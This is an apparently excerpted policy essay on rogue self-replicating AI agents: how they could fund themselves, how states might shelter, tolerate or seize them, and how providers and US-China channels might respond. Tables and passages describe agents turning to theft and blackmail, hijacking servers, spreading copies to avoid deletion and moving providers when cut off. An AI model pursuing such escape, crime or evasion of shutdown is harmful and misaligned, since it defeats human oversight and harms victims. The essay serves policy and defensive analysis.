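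Ball borrows the term "self-sovereign" from the computer scientist Dawn Song for agents that choose their own actions, pay for their own computing, move between providers and adapt to new conditions. He expects many to earn money from online piecework at first, but thinks competition would push prices down until the work barely covered their costs. Some would then turn to crime, including theft and blackmail, because it pays better. On this account, an agent could become a criminal without malice if it had a long-term goal that it couldn't pursue without money and hardware.

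Ball's claim that such agents are inevitable is harder to accept. He gives good reasons why companies will build agents with the necessary skills, and reports meeting wealthy people who intend to release such agents, but neither point shows that the agents would survive for long. He concedes that operating independently may be unprofitable for them, in which case there would be few of them.

The hardware for a small agent is cheap. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. If an agent were good enough at crime to collect one ransom payment at the 2025 median of about $60,000, that payment would keep a smaller model running on the A100 for three to seven years, or a larger one on the two H100s for about a year.

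### What a state can grant or deny

| What an agent needs | How a state could provide it | How a state could deny it | How an agent might manage anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Let it rent or buy chips in a local data centre | Make data centres check their customers; restrict the sale of chips | Hijack servers abroad or use home computers |
| Power | Leave the site connected | Disconnect it | Spread over many small sites |
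| Money | Let local exchanges and payment companies serve it | Freeze its accounts | Hold cryptocurrency directly |
| A provider that does not cut it off | Ignore foreign complaints about the provider | Order the provider to close the account | Move its copies to another company |

A government could protect a rogue agent just by leaving a machine switched on. Bulletproof hosting companies already sell this service to human criminals.

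The larger a rogue agent is, the more it would gain from a haven. A model that runs on one chip could survive on hijacked servers or a computer in someone's home, so a change in government policy might hardly affect it. The most capable models need specialised equipment, large amounts of power and technicians to replace parts. A friendly host would make such an agent much safer and much harder to find.

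### Why a state might shelter one

A state could easily deny involvement with a rogue agent. A government accused of sheltering hackers has to explain why they are still free, but a government accused of sheltering an agent could say it knew nothing about it and blame the company that built it. After the OpenAI incidents, many people might believe this. A state could even attack with its own software and blame an escaped American model.

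A state might also shelter or exploit a rogue agent for revenue, especially if the state is poor and under sanctions. North Korea already uses human hackers to steal cryptocurrency on a large scale. An agent that stole money and paid generously for electricity and protection might appeal to a local official even if the national government gained little. Cambodian and Burmese scam compounds survived partly because powerful people allegedly shared in the business.

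The most valuable thing an escaped agent could bring a state is its own weights. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States still has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A copy of a leading American model would be useful to China and perhaps more useful to Russia, which is further behind. Ordinary cybercrime offers no equivalent, because the FSB can't copy a hacker it recruits.

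Finally, a government might do nothing because nobody at home was complaining. Officials would have to spend time and money to find and remove an agent that was robbing only foreigners, and the request to do so might come from a hostile country.

 That is a weak motive for protecting an agent actively, but it would be enough to explain leaving one alone.

### Why it might refuse

The agent could turn on the state sheltering it. Fear of the local police restrains Russian ransomware groups, but an agent has no body to imprison or family to threaten, and the state can't offer it a comfortable retirement. The state could threaten to disconnect it, but that threat would be much weaker once the agent had copies elsewhere.

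A state can also get most of the benefits of a rogue agent more safely by downloading an open model, removing its safety training and running it under its own control. Deniability might still be a reason to use a rogue agent, as it is with criminal gangs, but a government can also hide an agent it controls.

Data centres are also easier to find than hackers. A large one needs a building, a grid connection, cooling and thousands of imported chips. Foreign governments could identify the owner, impose sanctions or attack the site. This argument applies mainly to large models, since a small one can run on a single chip that draws less power than many household appliances.

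Deliberately sheltering a rogue AI agent seems less worthwhile for a state than tolerating a ransomware group, because the state would have less control over the agent and less need for its skills. A government might want the agent's weights, but it would not have to keep the agent running to get them.

### Deleting copies

Arresting a hacker removes him and his knowledge, at least until his release, whereas deleting one copy of an agent leaves the other copies as capable as before. If investigators had a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, they would have a 36 per cent chance of finding every copy if there were 20, and a 0.6 per cent chance if there were 100.

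The copies would probably not be independent, which would help investigators. They might share passwords, bank accounts or a way of contacting one another, so capturing one copy could lead investigators to many more. A security update could also close the route they all use to spread.

The speed of replication also matters. In Palisade's tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite. If every copy lasted ten days, the number of copies would grow as long as each one made more than one new copy in that time. It is unknown whether an agent could do this against real defences.

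As in the reservoir model, rogue agents could not be completely removed while a haven existed, because new copies would keep arriving from it. Even without a haven, anyone could download an open-weight model again and restart an agent built on it, though the new agent would lack the old one's money and records.

### Four ways an agent could end up in a haven

#### Active use

Officials might give a rogue AI agent tasks and, in return, the computing power it needs to keep running. The closest precedent is Alexsey Belan, who allegedly worked for the FSB on the Yahoo hack in exchange for safety.

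The arrangement would be unstable, and it seems the least likely of the four cases to last. If the agent reliably obeyed the state, it would no longer be rogue, and its attacks would be ordinary state hacking, like North Korea's. If it did not, officials would be relying on something they could neither trust nor punish.

#### Tolerance

A government might know about a rogue agent and leave it alone as long as it spares domestic targets. The obvious model is the Russian ransomware groups that avoid victims in the Commonwealth of Independent States, but it is less clear why an agent would follow such a rule. It might conclude that attacking local victims would get it disconnected. But an agent with copies in ten countries would have to spare victims in all ten or accept losing some of the copies.

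More plausibly, a person would write the rule into the agent's instructions before releasing it. That person could be one of the enthusiasts Ball has met, or a criminal who wanted an income without the daily work. If he lived in Russia, foreign police would again have to ask Russia to arrest him, and the existing haven would protect both him and his agent. This is the most direct way today's arrangement could extend to AI.

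#### Incapacity

A government may want to remove an agent but lack the means. The GameOver Zeus network of hijacked computers is a better comparison here than Somali piracy. Most owners of hijacked computers don't know that a criminal is using them, and many live in countries with capable police. Somali pirates worked from a coast that no government controlled, but an agent needs reliable power and modern chips, which are scarce in such places.

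The first rogue agent to survive outside human control will probably do so on poorly protected servers in several rich countries. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure would be useless against governments that were already trying to help stop the agent. Those governments would need technical assistance and quick warnings.

#### Seizure of the weights

A state could also find the agent, copy its weights and delete the running system. Privateers did something similar when they captured an enemy ship and put their own crew aboard. The closest parallel in cybercrime comes from Milan Patel, who recalled that Russians whom the FBI had named to Moscow later turned up working for their government.

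A government whose own models are behind has more reason to seize a rogue agent running on a secret American model than to shelter it. The government would get the model without the risk of an uncontrolled agent, and could truthfully announce that it had shut the agent down. No outsider could check whether it had kept a copy. Seizure would be pointless if the agent ran on open weights, which every government can already download, so a state might ignore such an agent. A state's response to an escaped agent may therefore depend mostly on which model the agent uses.

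### Duties on compute providers

The surest way to avoid these cases is to stop valuable weights from leaving the developer. Some companies have loosened their rules on this. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release.

Governments could also require companies that rent out computers to verify customers' identities, keep records, look for signs that AI agents are replicating, and close an account promptly after a credible warning. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ball, who opposes many restrictions on AI, thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

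Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent powerful hardware, though it could pay a person to open the account. Detection is less promising because a replicating agent moves very large files and starts new AI services, as many legitimate customers do. Neither duty would do much to stop an agent from using stolen access, because the account would belong to a real company.

Ball goes further and proposes permanent identity numbers for agents. An agent that worked for someone would carry a number linked to that person. An agent without an owner would have its own number and could do legal work. If it committed a crime, companies would refuse its business and freeze its assets. He argues that a complete ban would push harmless agents into crime, just as prohibition pushed the drug trade into crime.

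The scheme might work on agents that respond to incentives, but it has the same gap as financial sanctions on hackers, because an agent on the blacklist could move to a country whose companies ignored the list. Countries would also disagree in good faith about what counts as a haven, since one might license independent agents that another had banned.

Export controls on chips could limit how much hardware reaches states that might shelter rogue agents. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced licence requirements for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Licence records could also help show where a large agent might run, but they would miss older chips and smuggled ones.

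### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese delegates at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing, but alarm in both governments over Mythos revived the idea in May 2026.

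On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese text, which used the term "AI incidents". Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48 (2026). The American document did not specify who would run the channel or which kinds of incident would require its use.

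Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closed a hospital. An agent that quietly stole money might stay below that threshold for a long time.

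Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

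Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI in a speech at the same summit.

The channel could help most with incapacity, since a government can't remove an agent it doesn't know about. A warning would also make tolerance easier to recognise, because a government that had received the details could no longer claim it didn't know. But a warning about an escaped American model would reveal to China where to find the weights, so American officials might hesitate to use the channel when speed mattered most. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

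Russia is not part of the arrangement. A crisis over Taiwan could also close the channel with China, much as the invasion of Ukraine ended US talks with Russia on ransomware.

### Threats of sabotage

A government could also threaten to disable the computers that a haven refused to switch off. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They mainly discuss a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, but governments could make the same threat against a haven that let a dangerous agent run.

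Western police already take the milder step of seizing criminals' servers, as they did with LockBit's. Disabling the equipment might work better against an AI agent than against human criminals, because an agent can't leave its servers behind as LockBit's alleged leader could.

A threat to sabotage a data centre that runs a rogue agent is credible only if the victim knows where the agent is and can show that the host state is protecting it. A physical attack on a data centre in Russia or China would risk war between nuclear powers, so few people would believe a threat to launch one over theft. An attack would also leave copies of the agent in other countries untouched. Sabotage therefore makes most sense against one large, identifiable site in a country that could not easily retaliate, and even there only as a last resort.

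### Signs of a haven forming

No single observation would prove that a state was sheltering an agent. Each of the signs in the table has an innocent explanation that investigators would have to rule out.

| Possible sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A provider keeps serving an agent after detailed warnings, and the authorities take no action against it | The warning was wrong, or the police lacked the skill to check it |
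| The agent attacks many countries but spares equally exposed companies in one of them | It copied an exclusion from older malware, or cannot work in the local language |
| Police remove agents that rob local people and leave those that rob foreigners | Only local victims filed complaints |
| Copies return from the same country after other countries have deleted theirs | That country has many badly protected servers |
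| Local exchanges convert the agent's money despite requests to freeze it | The exchanges cannot tell that the customer is an agent |
| A state announces that it has shut an agent down, and its own models suddenly improve | Its researchers made the advance themselves |

A state's response to a specific request would be the best evidence of whether it was tolerating a rogue AI agent. If a foreign government supplied the address of a server and evidence of what was running there, a host state acting in good faith could disconnect it within hours and let outside experts examine the records. Extradition can stall over a suspect's nationality or fears of an unfair trial, but neither is a reason to leave a server running. Concerns about secrecy or the rights of other customers might justify some delay. If a capable government had neither acted nor explained itself after several weeks, it would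 be tolerating the agent.
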